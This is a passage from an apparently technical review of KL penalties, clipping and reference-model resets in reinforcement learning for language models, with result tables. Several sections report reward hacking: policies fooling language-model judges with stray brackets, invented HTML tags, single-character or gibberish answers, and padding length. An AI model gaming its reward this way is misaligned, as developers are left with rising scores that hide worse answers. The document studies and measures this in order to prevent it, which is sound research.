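$$\hat A_{i,t}^{\text{FRPO}} = \hat A_i - \beta \sum_{j \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,j})}$$

It matters whether the KL penalty is added to the reward before or after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a question are correct. Without a penalty, their advantages are all zero. If the penalty is in the reward, the only differences left are the small KL penalties, and the division magnifies them to the size of an ordinary difference between right and wrong answers. Lowering β doesn't help in such a group, since β cancels in the division. This may be why a penalty in the reward made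 GRPO collapse at every model size Yao and colleagues tried, whereas Shah and colleagues, whose method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, found that putting the penalty in the reward worked best.

Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The table averages their pass@16 results over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | No penalty | GRPO's penalty in the loss | FRPO |
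|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 4 billion | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 30 billion | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO beat training without a penalty at all three sizes. GRPO's penalty did better than no penalty at 4 billion parameters but worse at 30 billion, which suggests that some of the variation comes from differences between runs. The reported uncertainty comes from resampling the models' answers, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

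Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that penalizing each token for the KL of later tokens doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. Their evidence is that WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty, averaged 10.6% on questions that require a search engine, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. WARP differs from GRPO in more than its penalty, so FRPO's results are a more direct test, but they cover only mathematics.

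Zhang and Ba also found that noise in the KL estimate can matter more than bias. They calculated the divergence exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and estimated the remainder from one extra sample. With the same moving reference, GRPO's $k_3$ scored 34.8% on the search questions, while the less noisy estimate scored 36.4% using $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$ and 42.3% using $\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference} \,\|\, \text{policy})$. On average, $k_3$ already follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference} \,\|\, \text{policy})$, so most of the improvement to 42.3% came from reducing noise, and correcting the direction alone would have gained much less.

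### What remains of the earlier ablations

Most comparisons that isolated the penalty in reasoning recipes put it in the loss, where unweighted $k_3$ is the usual form. They therefore tested a noisy pull towards the reference model under a slightly different divergence. This matters more the further the policy is from the reference model. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.55, the true rate and the $k_3$ rate agree to within 1%. If the reference model gives it 0.01 and the policy gives it 0.5, the true rate is more than twice the $k_3$ rate. The error is therefore a more plausible explanation for poor results late in a run than early on.

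Incorrect estimation of the KL term can't explain all the results in favour of dropping the penalty. Hu and colleagues got lower scores with a penalty in PPO's reward as well as with one in the loss, although they didn't report its strength. In Shah and colleagues' code experiment, no version of the penalty matched training without it. The same error was presumably also present in results that favour keeping the penalty, where a loss-side penalty stabilised Liao and colleagues' visual model and raised Archer's coding score.

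In the 30-billion-parameter FRPO experiment, removing GRPO's KL penalty gained about three points, but replacing it with a better-built penalty gained eleven. An ablation that compared only GRPO's penalty with no penalty would have missed the larger gain. The earlier ablations are therefore evidence against GRPO's penalty at the strengths they tried, but only weak evidence against KL penalties in general.

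### Why a fixed reference holds back long runs

A fixed reference model eventually stops progress even when the gradient is exact. In the worked example with three responses, further training can't raise the success rate above 76% at β = 0.5. A smaller β raises that limit, but the policy takes longer to reach it. As a model masters its training problems, fewer groups contain the mix of right and wrong responses it learns from, but the penalty still applies to every token. The second training stage in He and colleagues' work, where the penalty pulled the model back towards its old reference, may have been an early case of this.

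NVIDIA's ProRL recipe deals with the problem by resetting the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up that trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The researchers set β to 0.0001 and the clipping limits to 0.8 and 1.4, with four updates per batch. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the current policy into the reference model and cleared the optimiser's state.

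Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. The first run ended with a sharp fall in scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. After a reset, the second run kept the same settings, and validation scores rose again. Later runs changed the data, penalised responses that did not end, doubled the number of responses per prompt for a time, and finally doubled the length limit to about 16,000 tokens. The finished model improved on the original by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from the model learning to put answers in the required tags.

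*Scaling Up RL* mentions hundreds of thousands of steps, which is hard to reconcile with the computing time. On 32 GPUs, 16,000 GPU-hours is about 500 hours, which leaves at most 18 seconds per step for 100,000 steps. Generating and scoring 4,096 long responses at each step would take much longer, so the number of batches was probably far smaller.

The second run is the best evidence for resets, but NVIDIA's team also cleared the optimiser's state, which could have caused some of the recovery, and they don't report a run with only one of the two changes. They suggest that the penalty may dominate the loss, which is surprising when β is only 0.0001. Their use of plain $k_3$ may explain it. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and 0.00001 under the policy, $w$ is 50,000, and even at this β the penalty's weight on the token is about 5, several times a typical advantage.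 The corrected penalty's weight would be about 0.001. Resetting the reference returns every $w$ to 1, so some of the benefit of a reset may come from fixing a problem that a better estimate would have avoided.

Liu, Diao and colleagues also compared ways to stop the policy's entropy from collapsing. Starting from GRPO without a penalty, they tried adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001, DAPO's higher clipping limit, or an entropy bonus that switches on when needed. All three helped, so the KL penalty was not the only way to maintain entropy. The final recipe combined it with the higher clipping limit.

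### Where repeated resets lead

Resets change the objective in the same way as using the old policy as the reference, where every exact round multiplies the policy by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and training fully converges before each reset, then after $i$ stages

$$\pi_i(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{i-1}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the solution for a single penalty of strength $\beta/i$ towards the starting model. Ten full stages at β = 0.001 end where one stage at 0.0001 would. In the worked example, with β = 0.5:

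| Stages | Wrong response | First correct response | Second correct response | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

If the reference is reset after each stage of training, the penalty no longer sets a fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the original model. When one response earns even slightly more reward than another, each stage multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by the same factor, until the policy produces only the top-scoring response. This is harmless if the reward is right, but if it is wrong, the penalty only delays the policy's convergence on the response that the reward wrongly scores highest.

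The two correct responses stay in a ratio of 2 to 1 at every stage, despite the resets. Under the ordinary gradient without a penalty, that ratio drifted to 14 to 1, and clipping does nothing to restore it after such a drift.

In practice, this protection depends on training converging, and a β as small as 0.0001 does little to hold the policy at the 2 to 1 mixture. If the ratio has drifted to 14 to 1 when the reference is reset, the new reference has that ratio too, and the penalty then works to keep the policy near 14 to 1. A reset makes any drift permanent, whether the reward or chance caused it.

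The equivalence with $\beta/i$ also requires the usual direction of the divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Plain $k_3$ follows the gradient of the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, for which the best policy has a different formula. With that divergence, two full stages would leave the wrong response at about 10% instead of 4%, though the ratio between the correct responses would still be 2 to 1.

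### A reference that trails the policy

A reset changes the reference abruptly. Zhang and Ba change it gradually, using an exponential moving average (EMA) of the model's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow \eta\, \theta_{\text{ema}} + (1-\eta)\, \theta$$

The recommended settings for the averaged reference are η = 0.99 and an update every 10 steps. If the weights moved in a straight line at constant speed, the average would eventually lag about 1,000 steps behind them. After 500 steps, the starting weights still make up about 60% of the average, so in a short run this reference stays fairly close to a fixed one.

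The pull toward a fixed reference grows with the total distance the policy has moved, while the pull toward a moving-average reference grows with how fast the policy is moving. If the policy stops, the average catches up and the penalty disappears. A moving-average reference therefore limits speed, as clipping does, but over hundreds of steps instead of within one batch. It reduces stability only slightly. In Zhang and Ba's analysis, which assumes that the gradient and curvature change slowly, training is stable if the product of the learning rate, β and the largest curvature stays below 1 + η. This limit is 1.99 in their setting, compared with 2 for a fixed reference.

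Zhang and Ba trained the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model as NVIDIA on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 43.0% to 50.3% with ordinary GRPO and to 52.8% with the moving average, which also increased the number of problems solved within 16 attempts. On the search questions, they trained a 3-billion-parameter base model, and the moving average alone raised GRPO's average from 31.2% to 34.8%. All these runs kept a KL penalty. They state that a small positive β was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all the weights, even though their version of GRPO also used DAPO's raised clipping limit. They give no scores for β = 0.

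### Penalties in large training runs

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the KL penalty and used almost no clipping. In the first reinforcement-learning stage, it set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each batch of 8,192 new responses was split across 16 steps, so each reference lasted for 25 batches.

Guo and colleagues set the clipping parameter ε to 10, where 0.2 is common, which allows probability ratios between −9 and 11. Since a ratio can't be negative, clipping never stopped a token's probability from falling, and it stopped a rise only once the probability had reached eleven times its starting value within a batch. They report that a lower setting cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability. DAPO, which also made 16 updates per batch, did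 the reverse, dropping the KL penalty and keeping tight clipping. Both recipes produced strong reasoning models, so neither the usual KL penalty nor the usual tight clipping is indispensable for checkable problems.

DeepSeek still used a KL term in V3.2 at the end of 2025, and Zhang and Ba cite a 2025 report on Kimi, Moonshot AI's family of models, as another large-scale example. V3.2 also kept clipping and further limited stale data by discarding any response with a negative advantage if the policy had moved too far since sampling it, as measured by the response's average log-ratio.

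*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefited from different KL penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in domains such as mathematics. DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, agent and general tasks together, using rules to score the reasoning and agent tasks and a reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt to score the general ones. A stronger penalty on the general tasks would fit the penalty's original purpose of keeping a policy where a learned reward is reliable, but DeepSeek doesn't say which domains received one.

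## What happens without the penalty when the reward can be exploited?

Without the KL penalty, a model trained on an exploitable reward can reach high scores while its answers get worse, and clipping doesn't reliably prevent this. In the most direct comparison, removing the penalty helped or made little difference when a rule checked the answers, but ruined one of two models when a small language model judged the answers. The penalty isn't a reliable safeguard either. One study found that it had little effect beyond stopping training early, another found no penalty strength that helped, and a theorem shows that it can fail under some kinds of reward error.

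### Where a proxy reward can be trusted

Learned reward models and language-model judges are proxy rewards, stand-ins for what developers want. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe how it fails on other responses. If longer answers are always better among the training responses, the reward model learns to favour length. Once the policy writes much longer answers, extra length may no longer improve them, but it still raises the score.

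A phrase that appears in one response in a million is probably missing from a set of 100,000 comparisons, so the reward model may overrate it. Clipping doesn't keep such a phrase rare, because the clipping interval resets with each batch.

A strong enough KL penalty can keep the phrase rare. In the exact solution, overrating the phrase by $\Delta$ multiplies its odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so its probability stays below 1% only if $\Delta$ is less than about $9.2\beta$. This limit is 0.46 at β = 0.05, but only 0.009 at β = 0.001, a common value in reasoning recipes.

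Gao and colleagues measured the decline by letting a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for human judgment. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy models. They then trained a policy against each proxy with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the large model's score followed

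$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is back at its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far. Gao and colleagues also found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to them. If both patterns held throughout, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. PPO's limit on each step slows this movement but doesn't end it.

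Similar patterns appear with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods such as DPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to the analysis. Its law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters.

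### The same problems with a rule and with a judge

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, varied both the reward and the restraint on the policy. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In half of the runs, a rule checked the final answer. In the others, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was given the problem and the correct answer, and rated the response's correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

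| Restraint | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the rule gave the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the judge gave the reward, the larger model fell far below its starting accuracy unless something restrained it. Ackermann and colleagues saw models add excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's ratings. The models learned to exploit the judge even though it was given the correct answer and its task was close to simple comparison.

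The size of the penalty's benefit is uncertain. For the smaller model, the gain of 3.5 points is less than the unpenalised result's standard deviation of 3.8 over three seeds. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes mainly from the larger model, for which Ackermann and colleagues report no spread. They also took β = 0.05 from other experiments without tuning it for mathematics. A weaker penalty might have hurt performance less with the rule-based reward, but also given less protection against exploitation of the judge. Even with the penalty, both judge-trained models finished 17 to 20 points below the rule-trained ones.

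The rule-based runs were also somewhat vulnerable, because their reward covered formatting as well as correctness. A response could earn up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for following the format. Without regularisation, the smaller model concentrated on the format and reached lower accuracy than with gradient regularisation. Each component was hard to cheat by itself, but combining them gave the model too much incentive to favour the easier one.

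All of these runs made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The row without a restraint therefore shows training with neither active clipping nor a penalty. The experiment shows what the penalty contributes in that setting, but not whether active clipping would have saved the larger model.

### Learned reward models and early stopping

Ackermann and colleagues ran a second comparison on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They trained reward models on the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, then had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the trained policies' answers with reference answers. They tuned the strength of each restraint and stopped each run early based on its win rate on the training prompts.

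| Restraint | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The fixed KL penalty added between four and nine points at every size, although a finding by Gao and colleagues seems to count against the penalty. In their experiments, the true score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty made the score level off sooner, which they compared to early stopping, and widened the gap between the proxy's score and the true one.

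If the KL penalty had no effect beyond that of early stopping, it should have added little on AlpacaFarm, where every run already stopped early. The step limit may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues used PPO, whose clipping slowed the policy's movement, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty did. The AlpacaFarm runs had no active step limit, so the KL penalty may have helped slow the policy instead. The models and rewards also differ, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be sensitive to training settings.

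Stopping early also requires knowing when true quality has peaked. A developer without a trustworthy second measure sees only the proxy's score, which keeps rising after that point.

Resetting the reference model helped more on TL;DR, the task of summarising Reddit posts. A larger reward model substituted for human judgment, and the figures are win rates against reference summaries.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
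|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resetting the reference helps because it weakens the effective penalty, which falls to $\beta/i$ after $i$ full stages. They kept the original reference for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and lowered β on the same schedule. This beat a constant β but fell short of resets, so the weaker penalty can't explain the whole gain. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that each new reference also keeps the policy in a region where the reward model has proved accurate. The reward model's errors on the policy's own responses did shrink late in each stage, after the reward had stopped rising, which makes long stages worthwhile even though they take more compute. On AlpacaFarm,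 however, resets beat the fixed penalty at only one of three model sizes.

### Penalising steep gradients

Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every column of the GSM8K and AlpacaFarm tables. It doesn't measure distance from the old policy or from a reference model. With $J$ for the policy's expected proxy reward, it maximises

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

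where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The second term favours places where small changes to the weights barely change the score. To avoid expensive second derivatives, the training code computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two. In one set-up this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

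The method assumes that undeserved high scores often sit on narrow peaks. For example, adding odd brackets to a wrong answer can change a judge's score a great deal while hardly changing the answer's quality. Ackermann and colleagues proved a link between flat optima and accurate rewards, but their proof assumes a policy that chooses continuous actions from a bell curve and a true reward that never changes abruptly. Text doesn't clearly meet either condition. In a mathematics problem, for instance, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

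The experiments support the idea better than the theorem does. In the judge runs, the gradient grew as the hacking began. But Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail where a reward is wrong over a wide, flat region. A reward model that smoothly overrates length might be one example. The comparison with KL on GSM8K was also slightly uneven, because they tried two learning rates each for gradient regularisation and unrestrained training but report only one for the KL penalty.

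Ackermann and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH problems. Accuracy reached 57.6% with gradient regularisation and 54.8% with unrestrained training. After step 250, the unrestrained model improved only on the easiest fifth of problem categories and got worse on the rest. They call this hacking a rule-based reward, but the term fits loosely because solving easy problems is part of what the reward was meant to encourage. An additional reward for words such as "First" and "Next" may have contributed to the pattern.

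### Exploitation while clipping is active

In two experiments with active clipping and no KL penalty, the model learned to exploit the reward. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with GRPO. They set β to zero and the clipping limits to 0.8 and 1.28, and made four updates per batch. A rule checked each answer first. If the rule rejected it, a small language model checked it again, because rules often don't match equivalent answers such as "45°" and "π/4".

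Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned one of these second-opinion models to recognise correct answers better. After about 450 iterations, the rewards it gave surged, but fewer answers were correct according to GPT-4o, which they used as an independent check. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of meaningless text. The same happened on general science questions, where the final score of 35.9% was slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%. The experiment shows that clipping alone wasn't enough to prevent this, but it doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have helped, because no run included one.

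The second-opinion model's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well it resisted exploitation. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it marked as correct from 49% to 62%, but also raised the success rate of one attack, a misleading opening sentence, from 21.7% to 35.0%. Before fine-tuning, a full training run with the model had finished without apparent exploitation and raised the policy's average score from 55.0 to 57.3. In a separate test, however, that version accepted answers made of meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time, so the policy may not have found the weakness.

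For this task, replacing the verifier with xVerify-3B, which outputs a verdict without first reasoning in text, removed the need for a KL penalty. Without the penalty, xVerify-3B's rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o throughout training, and accuracy kept rising. Six kinds of attack succeeded against it at most 1.1% of the time.

Rule-based checkers also make mistakes, but mostly by rejecting correct answers, which slows learning without giving the policy an easy way to earn undeserved rewards. The checkers that Huang and colleagues tested were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but rejected about 14% of correct ones.

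An older experiment on a tiny model showed the same difference between true and learned rewards. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter model to reach a target by combining three or four numbers. When they used the true reward with clipping and no KL penalty, accuracy rose throughout training. When they used a learned reward model with clipping as the only restraint, accuracy soon fell to zero. Asked to make 24 from 4, 3, 2 and 7, the policy produced a calculation ending in 12 and still received a reward of 3.5. Correct solutions to two other puzzles received 6.0 and 8.9.

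Zhang and colleagues also tried KL penalties with the learned reward. Each was either so strong that the policy stopped learning or so weak that accuracy still fell. They don't report the values they tried, so they may have missed a narrow range that works. As an alternative, they heavily penalized any response containing a token outside the reference model's most likely tokens, those that together make up 95% of its probability. This delayed the decline, but after 2,500 steps accuracy dropped below its starting level. Restricting responses to plausible tokens didn't keep whole calculations similar to the reward model's training data.

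### A different step limit

Changing the limit on each update can reduce some forms of exploitation even when it can't keep the model close to the reference model. Çağatan and colleagues tested this by replacing clipping with a quadratic penalty on the probability ratio. The gap between AlpacaEval's raw and length-adjusted win rates suggests how much of a score comes from longer answers.

| Step limit | KL penalty | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, adjusted | GSM8K | Average of six capability tests |
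|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 3.5% | 5.2% | 76.2% | 60.3% |
| Clipping | Yes | 18.2% | 7.3% | 81.3% | 53.1% |
| Clipping | No | 16.4% | 8.2% | 68.3% | 50.5% |
| Quadratic penalty | Yes | 17.1% | 11.3% | 79.7% | 57.7% |
| Quadratic penalty | No | 16.1% | 11.6% | 78.9% | 57.2% |

With clipping, responses grew longer as the reward rose, and the raw win rate exceeded the adjusted one by 8 to 11 points. With the quadratic penalty, response lengths stayed stable and the gap was about 5 points. Removing the KL penalty didn't widen the gap with either clipping or the quadratic penalty.

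The KL penalty mattered more for capabilities. Dropping it lowered the GSM8K score by 13 points under clipping, but by less than one point under the quadratic penalty. A step limit that pulls the policy back may therefore replace some of the KL penalty's effect in a run of this length, though a different β could change the comparison. On mathematics with checkable rewards, the two step limits led to similar accuracy in most tests, but with the quadratic version each batch could be reused more times before training collapsed.

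### Errors that a KL penalty can't contain

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, where extremely high scores are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then greatly raise its average score by giving a few vastly overrated responses slightly more often, which hardly changes its divergence.

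For example, suppose the chance of a score above $t$ falls as $1/t^3$. A policy can raise its average score by about 10 in either of these ways:

| Score of the overrated responses | Reference probability | Policy probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

The second policy has the same average reward but a far smaller KL divergence. The measured reward can grow without bound while the divergence and the true improvement both go to zero. No positive β rules out such policies, although Kwa and colleagues stress that training may not produce them.

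Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models mostly found scores close to a bell curve. A further search looked for token sequences that one of the models scored too highly. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. So the theorem describes a possible failure that current reward models are not known to have.

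Light tails alone don't make it safe to weaken the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening it leads to unlimited true improvement if true quality has no upper limit and the reward's errors are both light-tailed and independent of true quality. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. If large errors occur only on mediocre responses, for instance, the highest scores can all go to mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall.

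Limiting rewards to a fixed range prevents heavy tails, but models can still hack the reward. The judge in the GSM8K experiment could give a score of at most 5, and training on its scores still left one model with 1.9% accuracy. For scores between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of $K$ limits the change in the average score to $\sqrt{K/2}$. At $K = 2$ this limit is 1, the full range of the scores, so it no longer restricts anything. An average divergence of 0.01 per token reaches $K = 2$ after 200 tokens.

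The last column of the table points to an alternative penalty. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

It squares the policy's probability before dividing by the reference model's, so it reacts much more strongly when a very rare response becomes more common. If the reward's error $X$ has a finite variance under the reference model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

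$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[X]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(X)\; \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

If the error has a standard deviation of 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.01, the average error can't change by more than 0.1, even if the tails are heavy. The best policy's probabilities also change in proportion to reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.49, 0.34 and 0.17, so the success rate is 51%, compared with 76% under the KL penalty.

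This protection is hard to use on long responses. The chi-squared divergence is at least $e^{K} - 1$, where $K$ is the KL divergence. An average KL of 0.01 per token gives $K = 10$ over 1,000 tokens, so the chi-squared divergence is at least 22,000 and the bound on the error is useless. A limit tight enough to guarantee anything would barely let the policy change. Penalizing each token separately would be more practical, but the guarantee for whole responses would no longer follow directly.

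### Training on rules, judges and reward models together

Developers often train one model on several kinds of reward, which makes a single β a poor compromise. In the GSM8K experiment, β = 0.05 lowered the smaller model's accuracy under the rule but prevented the larger model's collapse under the judge. A sensible recipe would set β by the source of the reward, with little or no penalty on problems that a reliable rule can check and a stronger penalty where a judge or reward model gives the score. DeepSeek's developers have reported using different strengths for different domains. Dropping the penalty on some problems also saves computation, because the reference model only needs to process the responses that carry a penalty.

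Several components can score the same response, so sorting prompts into "checkable" and "judged" isn't always enough. Huang and colleagues' reward first applied a rule that was nearly always right when it accepted an answer. Everything the rule rejected, including gibberish, went to a language-model judge, so a wrong answer needed only the judge's approval to earn the reward. When either component can grant the reward, the combination is at least as easy to exploit as the weaker component. Training with this kind of reward should therefore be restrained as much as training with a judge alone, even though most of the decisions come from a rule.

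Improving the reward can prevent more exploitation than strengthening the penalty. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs with β at zero, a more robust verifier prevented hacking. Gao and colleagues also considered retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. If their formula holds in every round and the distances add up, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final true score by $b\,d \log k$. Retraining helps because each new reward model learns from the policy's current responses.

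An independent check on the reward is useful with or without a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and the growing gap between its grades and the training reward revealed the hacking. In a run that mixes tasks, the average reward could hide such a gap, because real progress on mathematics might offset a decline on tasks scored by a judge. Developers therefore need to compare the training reward with the independent grades separately for each source of reward.

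None of these experiments trained one model on all three kinds of reward while applying the penalty to only some of them. In such a run, all the prompts would share one set of weights, so a habit that a judge rewards, such as adding tags, could spread to problems trained without the penalty. The rule that scores those problems would discourage the habit only if it led to wrong answers.

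## Does dropping the penalty cause forgetting, unreadable reasoning or loss of variety?

When a rule checks the answers, dropping the KL penalty usually causes little extra forgetting. The effect on variety differs across experiments. Researchers have barely tested how the penalty itself affects the readability of reasoning or refusals of harmful requests. Most of the evidence on those two questions comes from models trained with no penalty or a very weak one, and the changes in those models may have other causes.

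### Why a model can stay close to its start without a penalty

The best argument against a KL penalty is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so training mostly changes how often it does things it can already do. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from elsewhere, which may be far from anything the model would have written. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning therefore tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the original model.

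One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. Across dozens of settings, it compared accuracy on the new task with scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a programming test. As reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task, the benchmark scores barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with a drop in the benchmark scores, which was largest when the new task was mathematics. The reinforcement-learning runs used each batch once or twice, so clipping probably had no effect in some of them.

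To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. Forgetting followed the same curve when plotted against KL divergence from the starting network, whichever training method they used. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. Supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels calculated to stay closest to the starting network. Forgetting therefore depended on how far the network moved, and reinforcement learning did well because it moved the network less.

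Training on the model's own responses seems to be the important factor in limiting forgetting. Models trained with a simple method that used only their own correct answers kept their old abilities about as well as models trained with GRPO. Training with SimPO on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1, policy-gradient training converges to the always-successful policy closest to the starting policy if each round fits the policy completely to its own correct responses. In the earlier example with three responses, one such round would give probabilities of 0, 0.67 and 0.33, which is the closest successful policy. Ordinary training instead takes a small step and then samples again, and in that example it changed the ratio between the correct responses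 from 2:1 to 14:1.

The proof is also meant to cover imperfect fits whose errors add up to a finite amount, but that part can't hold in general. If one imperfect round changes the ratio to 9 to 1, every later round starts from there and nothing restores the original ratio. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not meet the theorem's assumptions, so the experiments support the tendency better than the theorem does.

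### Forgetting with the penalty on and off

Shenfeld and colleagues left the KL penalty out of all their language-model runs. Their results show that a model can keep its old abilities without the penalty, but not whether adding it would have preserved more of them.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) did test this in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown number puzzle. They then measured the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the rest, which also included competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives both in percentage points for the larger models. A negative drop is an improvement.

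| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

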